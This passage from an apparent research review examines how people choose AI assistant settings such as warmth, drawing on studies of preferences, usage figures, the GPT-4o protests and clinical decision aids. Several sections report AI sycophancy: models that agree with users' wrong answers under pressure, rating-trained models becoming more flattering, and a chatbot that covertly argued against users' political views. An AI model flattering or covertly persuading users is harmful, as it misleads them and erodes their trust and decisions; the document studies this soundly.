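Only one of these experiments measured regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI daily for five days. One group's AI had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and character. Another group's AI remembered earlier conversations, and the comparison group's AI had neither the summary nor the memory.

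Neither kind of personalisation significantly changed how much people regretted sharing information or the decisions they made during the study. Regret was an estimated 0.13 standard deviations higher with the questionnaire and 0.08 higher with memory. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.30, so a small increase is still possible. The main analysis doesn't support the suggestion in a figure caption that the questionnaire version may increase regret about sharing information.

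The result provides almost no evidence about regret over choosing a setting, because the researchers assigned the personalisation. Participants could still regret telling the AI too much. Five days is also a short time, given that even clinical trials lasting months may measure regret too early.

The trial gives limited evidence about how people react to behaviour they didn't ask for. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than those in the comparison group. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the difference. An AI that seems to presume familiarity may put people off. Users who had switched on personalisation themselves might react differently.

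Some attitudes changed over the five days whether or not the AI was personalised. People in all groups felt closer to the AI after each session and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were also more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots. The study had no group without an AI, so answering the same questions repeatedly may explain some of these changes, but they fit the idea that people's preferences adapt to what they use.

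### The missing trial of an explained menu

No known trial randomly assigns people to a menu that explains AI trade-offs and then measures the quality of their choices. Existing experiments each include part of this design. The 500 people who picked from three assistants got no explanation, and the warning-label trial gave its 2,610 participants a brief explanation but no choice.

The closest experiment is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), which asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to the chatbot, a randomly assigned half saw a chart predicting its personality, including how sycophantic or honest it would be. The predictions came from patterns of activity inside the language model. Anyone who disliked the prediction could rewrite the instructions and check again.

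People needed the chart's help, since their predictions were wrong for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. However, the researchers judged those predictions against the chart's forecasts, and its forecasts of sycophancy were only moderately accurate in earlier tests. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more, but they didn't revise their instructions any more often than people who hadn't seen the chart.

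More trust with no change in design isn't obviously an improvement. The chart may have raised trust by reassuring people that their instructions were fine, or just by looking scientific. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to test whether people understood what their chatbot was likely to do and whether that was what they wanted. They did ask people whether they had got the personality they were aiming for, but someone in Ruth's position would say yes.

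A fuller trial would be fairly simple for an AI company to run. It could randomly give new users either the present menu or one that explained what they would gain and lose at each level of warmth. Users would rank what they wanted from an assistant before they saw the menu. Researchers could then test whether users understood the trade-offs, check whether the setting they chose matched their ranking, and ask some months later whether they regretted the choice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose part of this work, which is to test whether openness about an assistant's style changes which assistant people prefer.

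## Stated priorities compared with the AI responses people reward

A settings menu works well only if people can say what they want from an assistant. Their stated priorities only weakly match how they rate AI answers. Specific requests, such as for shorter answers, match their ratings better than general priorities do.

### Estimating what people reward

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers asked 1,500 people to use sliders to show how important various qualities were in an AI, such as being factual, safe or creative. The participants then held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale that the researchers recorded as 1 to 100.

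In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these data to check whether people reward what they say matters to them. The analysis covered 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

A feature's weight is the number of rating points an answer gains by having more of that feature. Suppose Ruth sees four answers to one question, with 30, 40, 50 and 60 words, and rates them 52, 58, 64 and 70. Each extra ten words adds 6 points, so her weight on length is 6 points per ten words. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers estimated the weights of twelve text features together. They compared only answers to the same message, which prevents a hard question or a generous rater from distorting the result.

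They then let each weight vary with what people had said:

weight = average weight + γ × stated importance

Stated importance is how far above or below their own average a person rated a quality, in standard deviations. This adjustment is useful because people rate nearly every quality as important, with helpfulness averaging 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. If γ is zero, people who say a quality matters reward it no more than other people do.

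Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness by how closely an answer's meaning matched the question. The average weight was 3.69 points per standard deviation of this measure, and it rose by 0.69 (γ) for each standard deviation by which someone put helpfulness above her own average. Someone who put it one standard deviation above would give it a weight of about 4.4, and someone who put it one below would give it 3.0. Of the seven qualities, helpfulness showed the most consistent match between stated priorities and weights, but after correction for multiple tests the match was significant only with the raw slider scores.

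### Text measures and readers' perceptions

The match depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They tried three ways, and the table shows the average γ across all seven qualities for each:

| Measure | Example for factuality | γ, measure used alone | γ, all three used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combined text features | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict what readers find factual | 0.42 | 0.33 |
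| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 | 0.85 |

On average, people who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. They did not rate answers higher when those answers scored well on the single text feature.

The most likely reason is that the single text features were mostly poor measures. Readers found answers with more numbers and names hardly more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. Someone who asks for a factual assistant presumably has an overall impression in mind, which a count of capitalised words doesn't capture.

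Averaging may also help, because the opinions of many people are more reliable than a score for one answer. A well-liked model also tends to do well on every quality, but this can't explain the whole match, because the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

Even 0.93 is small, at about one rating point, given that the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. In 65.8% of cases, a statistical model with no personal information correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the sliders to the model, and none clearly improved its accuracy.

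### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, even though the survey had no question about it. This weight varied considerably from person to person. If it follows a bell curve across people, the estimated spread implies that about 9% prefer the shorter answer when other things are equal.

In written comments, about 7% of people asked unprompted at least once for shorter answers, and 24% for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. By a rough extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give longer answers no advantage. The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities on the sliders did not predict how much weight they gave length.

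A request about length probably predicts better because it names what the researcher measures, whereas a reader has to judge factuality from other cues. But people also made these requests after reading real answers, and they set the sliders before the conversations began, so the study can't separate the effect of being specific from that of experience.

It also can't show that specific requests work for everything, because the corresponding result for formatting was uncertain. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words, so people may have favoured longer responses more than they would with today's assistants. Using people's comments raised prediction accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

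ChatGPT's control for headers and lists is specific in this sense, but its Warmth control is not. Ruth could make a specific request for candour by telling her assistant to start with the biggest flaw in any plan. That might work better than a general label, but Chen and colleagues did not test such requests.

### Written instructions against past choices

Instead of asking people what they want, an assistant could learn from what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. The AI, Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices from different kinds of information:

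| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

Two of the harder past choices were enough to match the written instructions. The result for AI-written instructions suggests that words can convey these preferences but people struggle to find the right ones. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and the AI's averaged 1,546. Overall results were similar with GPT-5.4, except that the instructions it wrote did no better than people's.

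People also decided which kind of information the AI should use for some of the choices that could determine their bonus. When one kind made the AI more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than half.

The test favours past choices because it scores each method by how well it predicts more choices of the same kind, including inconsistent ones. For example, someone may prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Standard theory says the preference should not change, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Past choices had a bigger advantage among people who showed more patterns like this. An AI that learns from choices copies such patterns, while a written rule may leave them out. If the person would reject the pattern on reflection, the written rule might serve them better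 despite its lower score.

Ruth's choices and statements conflict in a similar way. She chose More warmth, but she ranks criticism of her plan above kindness. When an AI had both a person's choices and their written instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. The same stated preference could therefore influence one assistant more than another.

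### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 of the PRISM participants in 2025. They showed each participant their own 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because people easily agree with their own earlier words. When given the chance to edit the description, 47% did.

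Participants then talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which:

| Version | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating compared with the unadapted version, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with adjustments for the individual | 31.8% | 5.8 higher |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 higher |
| Unadapted | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written profile of the person | 17.7% | 3.6 lower |

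Training on ratings helped, but adjusting for the individual added only about 1.5 points. People were less satisfied with the version that used a written profile, largely because it gave shorter answers. The models were small, and some profiles contained only facts such as age and employment, so this is weak evidence against custom instructions in today's leading assistants.

Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after adjusting for length. Specific, tailored content was associated with an increase more than twice as large, so people were also rewarding something useful.

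Measures of what people reward often gave different results. People's highest-rated model was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. But measures of behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, matched their explicit judgments only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. A company that inferred preferences from engagement would often favour a different assistant from the one users said they liked best.

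Participants rated methods that use their explicit judgments or stated preferences as more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from data like chat history (53).

### The gap between accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested whether people approve of an assistant that puts truthfulness first. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no such instructions. They measured accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user argued for wrong answers. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

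| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.78 higher | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 higher | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 higher | 0.52 higher |

People also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, by 0.52 points. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which fits the earlier suggestion that ordinary assistants already agree with people about as much as people like.

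The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so participants had little chance to notice that the objective version was more accurate. The results therefore don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Participants were also left less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary version, and they may have found this loss of confidence unpleasant. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve two emails, and the final quality was about the same with every version, so greater independence brought these users no visible benefit.

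Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they did not separate agreement from tone. Respectfulness fell more than trust did, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner as well as its disagreement. If so, a version that disagreed warmly might close much of the gap.

### Why statements and ratings differ

Poor self-knowledge partly explains the gap between the priorities people state and the responses they reward. People wrote weak instructions about lotteries and couldn't tell which method predicted them better. In PRISM, participants' reasons for a choice closely matched how they perceived the answer but had little connection with its measurable features. Yet people who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, so they have some insight into features they can easily see.

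Poor measurement explains more of the mismatch in PRISM, because a match appeared once Chen and colleagues used other people's perceptions. It can't be the whole explanation, since even that match was small.

How much people reward a feature also depends on the conversation. Length was worth 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial topics. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Ruth may want kindness after a bad day and candour about her rent, and a single setting for all her conversations can't give her both. A record of her ratings would not easily solve this, because estimates of people's weights from half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half, mainly because each person had only about six conversations.

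Finally, ratings may reward things people would not endorse later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate AI answers immediately and again about two days later, usually after a related email had arrived. Trust fell for 32 of the 71 answers and rose for 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. This is suggestive evidence from a very small group. Trust was the only one of five ratings to change significantly, and that result would not remain significant after correcting for testing all five.

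The same problem can arise in training. In *RLHS* (2025), people were at first more satisfied with models trained on immediate feedback than with models trained on simulated hindsight, but the immediate-feedback models scored lower in hindsight and were less useful.

Later judgments are also an imperfect standard. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports what happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. By then, she may have come to prefer whatever behaviour she is used to.

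This last explanation seems the most plausible one for sycophancy, because a user can enjoy agreement long before she discovers its drawbacks. It poorly explains the preference for longer answers, which may just contain more useful information.

### Guided reflection

Reflection could also come before the assistant acts. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people work out their criteria in four steps:

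1. The person explains what is good or bad about a few examples of an AI's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which criteria the person is using and suggests others.
3. The person accepts or rejects these and may revise the earlier judgments.
4. The person judges another example, chosen because the system is unsure about it.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple game was behaving respectfully. A system that used reflective dialogue predicted their later judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

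Many participants' idea of respect changed during the dialogue. Some began with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and added conditions when an example challenged it. The dialogue may have helped them discover what they cared about. But they made the test judgments after the dialogue, so the system may have done better partly because it had suggested the criteria they later used.

Reflection is not always the most accurate method. In the car study, a simple model trained on 30 of each person's judgments reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for reflection. In the apple study, a similar model reached only 59%. The dialogues also took 16 to 18 minutes on average, far longer than most users would spend on a settings page.

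A shorter approach is to ask people to write down the criteria behind a specific choice. OpenAI has asked people to rank four answers to a prompt, explain their ranking and write their own criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), related work at the company, found that scores based on such criteria predicted rankings that weren't used to create the criteria. Ruth could do something similar by comparing a warm and a candid reply to her bakery plan and writing down what each one missed. Her assistant could then follow a rule she can read and correct.

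## Surveys and usage records of AI settings

Most people don't change their AI assistant's settings. In the few studies that give a figure, between a fifth and just over a quarter of people had changed how an assistant behaves or tried a model other than the default. There is almost no public information on the people who did.

### How many people change something

Two of the figures come from surveys. Enock and Margetts (2026) questioned 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) screened 1,071 people in the US and UK to find users who had customised an AI for *I wanted it to feel more personal*. The third figure comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that tested whether a chatbot could quietly change people's political views.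 In it, 3,160 American voters used a custom-built chatbot, and the researchers recorded which model they chose.

| Study | People | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use a chatbot at least weekly | Typically change its tone settings | At most 25% |
| Skjuve and colleagues | People with experience of social AI | Had personalised an AI in a lasting way | 20% |
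| Velez and colleagues | Voters in the eight-week experiment | Used the non-default model at least once | 28% |

The UK figure is an upper limit because it includes everyone except the 74.8% who said they don't change the tone settings, and some of those people were unsure. The share is probably lower in the general population, because participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. About 68% used a chatbot every week, compared with 35% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

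However, the survey question was whether people "typically" change the tone when they use a chatbot. Someone like Ruth, who set warmth to More once, months ago, might well answer no. OpenAI also introduced its Warmth control the same month as the survey, so few people had had time to find it.

Skjuve and colleagues asked whether people had personalised an "AI companion" in a more permanent way, for example with custom instructions. Someone who had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short might have answered no because they didn't think of it as a companion. Of the 213 people who said yes, the researchers later excluded 16 who seemed to have misunderstood what customising meant.

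In the field experiment, participants could switch from the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, to Claude Sonnet 5 in any conversation. The researchers labelled Claude Sonnet 5 "Pro" and presented it as more capable. Participants averaged about 64 conversations each over the eight weeks, yet 72% never tried Pro. The other 28% includes anyone who used it even once, so the share who made it their usual model must be smaller.

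Staying with the default may have been a reasonable choice. The default model was fast, and participants had a reason to want quick replies because they earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The result may also overstate how many people would change a behaviour setting, because "Pro" sounds like an improvement and "Candid" only sounds different.

### Reasoning models in ChatGPT

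The best-known company figures concern reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Choosing one is a value trade-off, because the answer may be better but takes longer. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it themselves. GPT-5 then introduced a router, which automatically sent some questions to a reasoning model.

A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

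Fast Company (2025) reported that 1% of non-paying users had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, but left out that this was a daily figure. A daily share of about 7% among Plus users could mean that all of them picked a reasoning model one day in fourteen, or that 7% picked one every day and the other 93% never did. OpenAI's figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

They also don't separate the questions that users sent to a reasoning model from those that the router sent there. The share of free users using a reasoning model rose at least sevenfold within days, most likely because the software had begun choosing the model for them.

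In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder points out that most users don't want to wait several minutes for an answer. Cost and impatience are both plausible reasons for the change. If impatience matters, some people who never picked a reasoning model had noticed the menu and preferred a fast answer.

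### Figures the companies have not published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the share of users who have changed a style or tone setting or written custom instructions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports what people use ChatGPT for, broken down by region, age group and type of first name, but has no figures on settings. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, which only paying users could reach through their model settings. It cited "limited usage" but gave no number.

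*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, compared heavy users with and without custom instructions. Automated checks for signs of emotional use gave similar results for both groups. Custom instructions therefore don't seem to be mainly a tool for people emotionally attached to ChatGPT, at least among its heaviest users.

Independent researchers have come close to measuring how many users have custom instructions. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) surveyed 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users about their settings, and asked the ChatGPT users to copy out any custom instructions. The paper does not report how many had them. Any such count would have been too high, because the survey first invited people to write instructions if they wanted them.

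Wang and colleagues found that the same models gave more varied answers through people's own accounts than when queried directly. Asked to suggest companies a person might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time when queried directly and 35% of the time through users' accounts. Assistants can draw on remembered conversations as well as settings, so a user who has never opened the settings page may still get answers that differ from other people's.

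### Staying with the first assistant

There is some evidence that people favour the assistant they tried first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) draws on 388 survey responses collected in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor.

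Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to habit and default effects, but it could also arise without either. People rated only the assistants they had used in the past six months. Those who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left more than six months earlier would not have rated it, which would raise that group's average rating. The survey also measured satisfaction but did not measure whether people stayed.

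Of the 170 active users with complete data, 82.4% used at least two AI assistants. The same may not be true of the general public, since nearly 80% of the sample used AI daily and many were software developers or students.

Continued use is also a poor sign of approval. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that subtly argued against their views on a universal basic income. Afterwards, they were slightly less willing to keep using it than people with the ordinary version, but they had sent about as many messages. The weekly payments probably led some of them to keep sending messages.

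### What users say they want

People express much more interest in controls in surveys than their behaviour suggests. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) asked 56 professional software developers to rate 33 possible controls, and 72.6% of their usefulness ratings were positive. The developers knew of the control in the tools they used in only about a third of cases. Some controls were only proposals, but existing ones are also hard to find because coding assistants scatter them across account pages, menus and project files.

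Low use of AI settings may be partly due to people not knowing about them. But calling a control useful in a survey takes less effort than finding and adjusting it, so better menus would probably close only part of the gap between how many people call these controls useful and how many use them.

The developers most wanted controls over the work itself. They wanted to see how good a suggestion was likely to be, hide suggestions below a chosen level of confidence, and set the length of replies. Many saw no need for settings that gave the assistant a persona. Koshchenko and colleagues also held seven design sessions, in which developers distinguished stable defaults for a whole project from quick changes for one task. These priorities may not apply to other users, since professional developers may want less warmth from an assistant than someone discussing a bad day.

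People who customise assistants for themselves want a wider range of things. In a study by Skjuve and colleagues, the 169 people in the final sample described their reasons in their own words. Some wanted emotional support or companionship, some wanted pushback, and others wanted more reliable answers, more practical help or a more playful assistant. The study included only people who had already customised an AI, so it can't show what everyone else wants. Skjuve and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which customising gives people an illusion of control over a system that a company still runs.

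That concern is reasonable because the company's instructions outrank the user's. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about the system prompts that companies write. Most wanted to know what these instructions contained and to have meaningful control over them, though the kind of control they wanted depended on the behaviour. They gave high priority to protecting privacy and avoiding bias. The survey was small, and people who have just learned that hidden instructions exist are likely to say they want to see them.

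Companies can also change those instructions without the user doing anything. Neumann and colleagues describe how xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, deleted an instruction on 9 July 2025 that allowed politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later. An assistant may therefore behave differently from one week to the next even if its user keeps the default.

The settings people want also depend on the conversation, as do their ratings of AI answers. The 60 participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* used sliders to adjust eight of a chatbot's traits, including decency, engagement and subservience. They talked with it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and how to lead a difficult team. People wanted a decent, engaged and helpful chatbot in all three conversations, but their other preferences varied. Some kept the same settings, while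 others adjusted them as they went along.

The study is weak evidence that many people would make such adjustments in ordinary use, because it kept the sliders on screen throughout and was meant for people to try them.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users care a great deal about how their assistant behaves. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model after many users complained (Engadget, *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*). OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback helped shape later models and the warmth controls.

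Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid". Fortune (2026) quotes another who wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune estimates this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

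The August 2025 protests show that some people care how an assistant behaves, so a complete lack of interest can't be why people leave settings alone. The protests also suggest that people may discover a preference only when they lose something. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model before GPT-5, so many of those who complained had grown used to it but may never have picked it from a menu.

But the protests are poor evidence of what other users thought. Users who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it, and neither did those who had found GPT-4o too agreeable. A hundred thousand people can post a lot of complaints even if they are only one user in a thousand. Nor does the others' silence show that they were content, because many may never have compared the two models.

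The protests also can't show exactly which behaviour people wanted to keep, because GPT-4o differed from its successors in many ways. Fortune reports that GPT-4o users partly blamed the additional safeguards in GPT-5.2, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. A warmth control might satisfy someone who missed the friendly tone but not someone who missed that relationship.

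People can strongly prefer an AI model without knowing its drawbacks. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was close to sycophantic, and Engadget notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model. Some of its defenders may have known about these drawbacks and still wanted it, while others, like Ruth, may not have known.

A company shouldn't decide whether to keep a model by counting users alone. If someone with a disability relies on a model every day, losing it could harm them far more than keeping it would inconvenience anyone else.

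### Differences between groups of users

There appears to be no public breakdown of who changes AI settings by age, education, language or skill. The nearest evidence is the UK survey's data on what people use chatbots for. Among weekly users, the odds of using a chatbot for each of five purposes were 16% to 26% lower with each extra decade of age. People with a degree had 86% higher odds of using one for practical tasks, but were not significantly more or less likely to use one for emotional support. People without degrees may therefore need a well-chosen warmth setting as much as graduates do, but it is unknown whether they are as likely to change it.

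In the study by Skjuve and colleagues, 60% of the people who had customised an AI were men and 62% were aged 25 to 44. These figures can't show whether men or younger adults are more likely to customise, because that would require the same details for the people who were screened out.

The gap in language coverage is even larger. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, but the three uptake figures come from people in the UK and the US. Skjuve and colleagues recruited only in those two countries to ensure that participants had good English.

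Some of the inequality comes from the products themselves. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave the menu for choosing between GPT-5.5's fast and reasoning versions only to people on paid plans, so even skilled free users could not use it.

Researchers could use existing data to partly answer the question of who changes tone settings. Enock and Margetts asked every participant about age, education and digital skills, and they have published their anonymised data.

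## What the clinical trials predict about AI settings

If a company explained the warmth trade-off on its settings page, users would probably learn something, and most would still keep the level they were given. Clinical trials support both expectations well, but they give much less reason to expect that users would choose settings that suit them better or regret their choices less. The four predictions below are specific enough for a trial to refute. Their confidence figures are judgements, because no formula converts the results of surgery and screening trials into predictions about a settings page.

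| Subject | Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Explaining the trade-off raises the share of users who make an informed, value-concordant choice by at least 10 percentage points | 80% | A 95% interval wholly below 10 points |
| Regret | After six months, average regret with and without the explanation differs by less than 5 points out of 100 | 90% | A 95% interval wholly beyond 5 points in either direction |
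| Defaults | At least 10 more users in every 100 have a given level of warmth when it is the default than when another level is | 90% | A 95% interval wholly below 10 points |
| Unequal uptake | Among users who have to find the menu themselves, people with a degree are more likely to change the setting, by at least 5 percentage points | 55% | A 95% interval wholly below 5 points |

The pooled ratio of 1.75 in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* would raise the share of users making an informed choice by about 22 points from a typical 29%, though a web page may well achieve only half of that. Most of the gain would come from users knowing more. The estimated chance that the explanation would bring settings even 5 points closer to users' own priorities is only about 40%, because exercises designed for that purpose reduced mismatched choices by just 4 points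 in the trials that Witteman and colleagues pooled. Sometimes there is also little room to improve. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 94.2% of people with a digital aid chose in line with their values, compared with 92.7% of the comparison group.

The pooled clinical result rules out an average fall in regret of more than about 3 points. Online aids look similar, though there is less evidence for them. Three trials in *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* gave an average fall of 1.55 points, with an interval from 6.00 lower to 2.90 higher.

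The default effect could be far larger than 10 percentage points. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, the share of cancer patients choosing life extension was 33 points higher when the form pre-selected it than when it pre-selected comfort. Those patients had the form in front of them, whereas most chatbot users never open the tone settings. The 10-point threshold is low because an explanation may weaken the effect, as a warning about defaults did in one experiment.

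Unequal uptake is the least certain prediction. In the Danish bowel-screening trial, people with the least and the most education used an online aid at almost the same rate. But they were sent a link, whereas finding a settings menu takes more familiarity with the product. The people least likely to find the menu may also need it most. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice was less likely to move people away from their initial leaning if they used AI less than once a week, perhaps because they were less aware of its bias towards agreeing with them.

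### How a setting differs from a treatment

A user can undo a setting in seconds, which should weaken any effect of an explanation on regret. It should also weaken the effect on knowledge, because someone who can switch back has less reason to read the explanation carefully. Being able to switch weakens the effect of a default only for people who try another setting, and most don't. It also protects users less than it seems to, because changing a setting doesn't undo decisions they have already made. If Ruth signs a ten-year lease because her assistant praised the bakery plan, turning warmth down the next day won't release her from the lease.

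Patients choose an operation once, while users experience a setting every day. Daily use should strengthen the default effect, because people get used to whatever they had first. It should also weaken the lasting effect of an explanation that users read once and forget.

First impressions of warmth are also unreliable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. People talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. They rated warm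 and cold versions about equally helpful throughout. Someone who chooses a warmth setting on her first day is therefore partly responding to an appeal that will fade.

Experience may protect users in another way. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the amount of flattery they are used to. If so, a user is most at risk just after turning up her assistant's warmth, when it agrees with her more than she expects.

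Users choose their AI settings without a clinician, which should strengthen the link between what they prefer and what they get. In the trial of two prostate cancer booklets, the urologists' recommendations largely determined treatment. The lack of a clinician should also weaken any effect of the menu on how sure users feel, because that seems to depend more on conversation than on reading. Defaults should have more influence, because nobody asks users whether the default suits them.

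The researchers who write decision aids usually have little to gain from which treatment a patient chooses. An AI company writes its own settings page, and it may profit if warm replies keep people talking. The company may therefore play down the drawbacks in its explanation, which should weaken the explanation's effect. Defaults could also have less effect on users who distrust the company, but users may not realise when they have reason to distrust it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot secretly argued against their views were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that it was trying to persuade them, but they trusted it about as much.

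The evidence is mixed on whether companies are making their models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 models from 17 companies. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Both results can be true, because a model can seek closer relationships with users without agreeing with them more often.

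Finally, a setting may affect people who did not choose it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made users less willing to repair a relationship after a dispute. In a shorter experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic assistant expected that getting someone close to them to understand it would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations).

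A setting's effects on other people shouldn't change what users learn from an explanation, but they weaken the case for treating informed choice as the only measure of success, because a user can knowingly choose a setting that harms someone else. This concern applies more to how much the AI agrees with users than to its tone, because Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly style alone didn't change how people judged their conflicts.

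### Users who don't know what help they need

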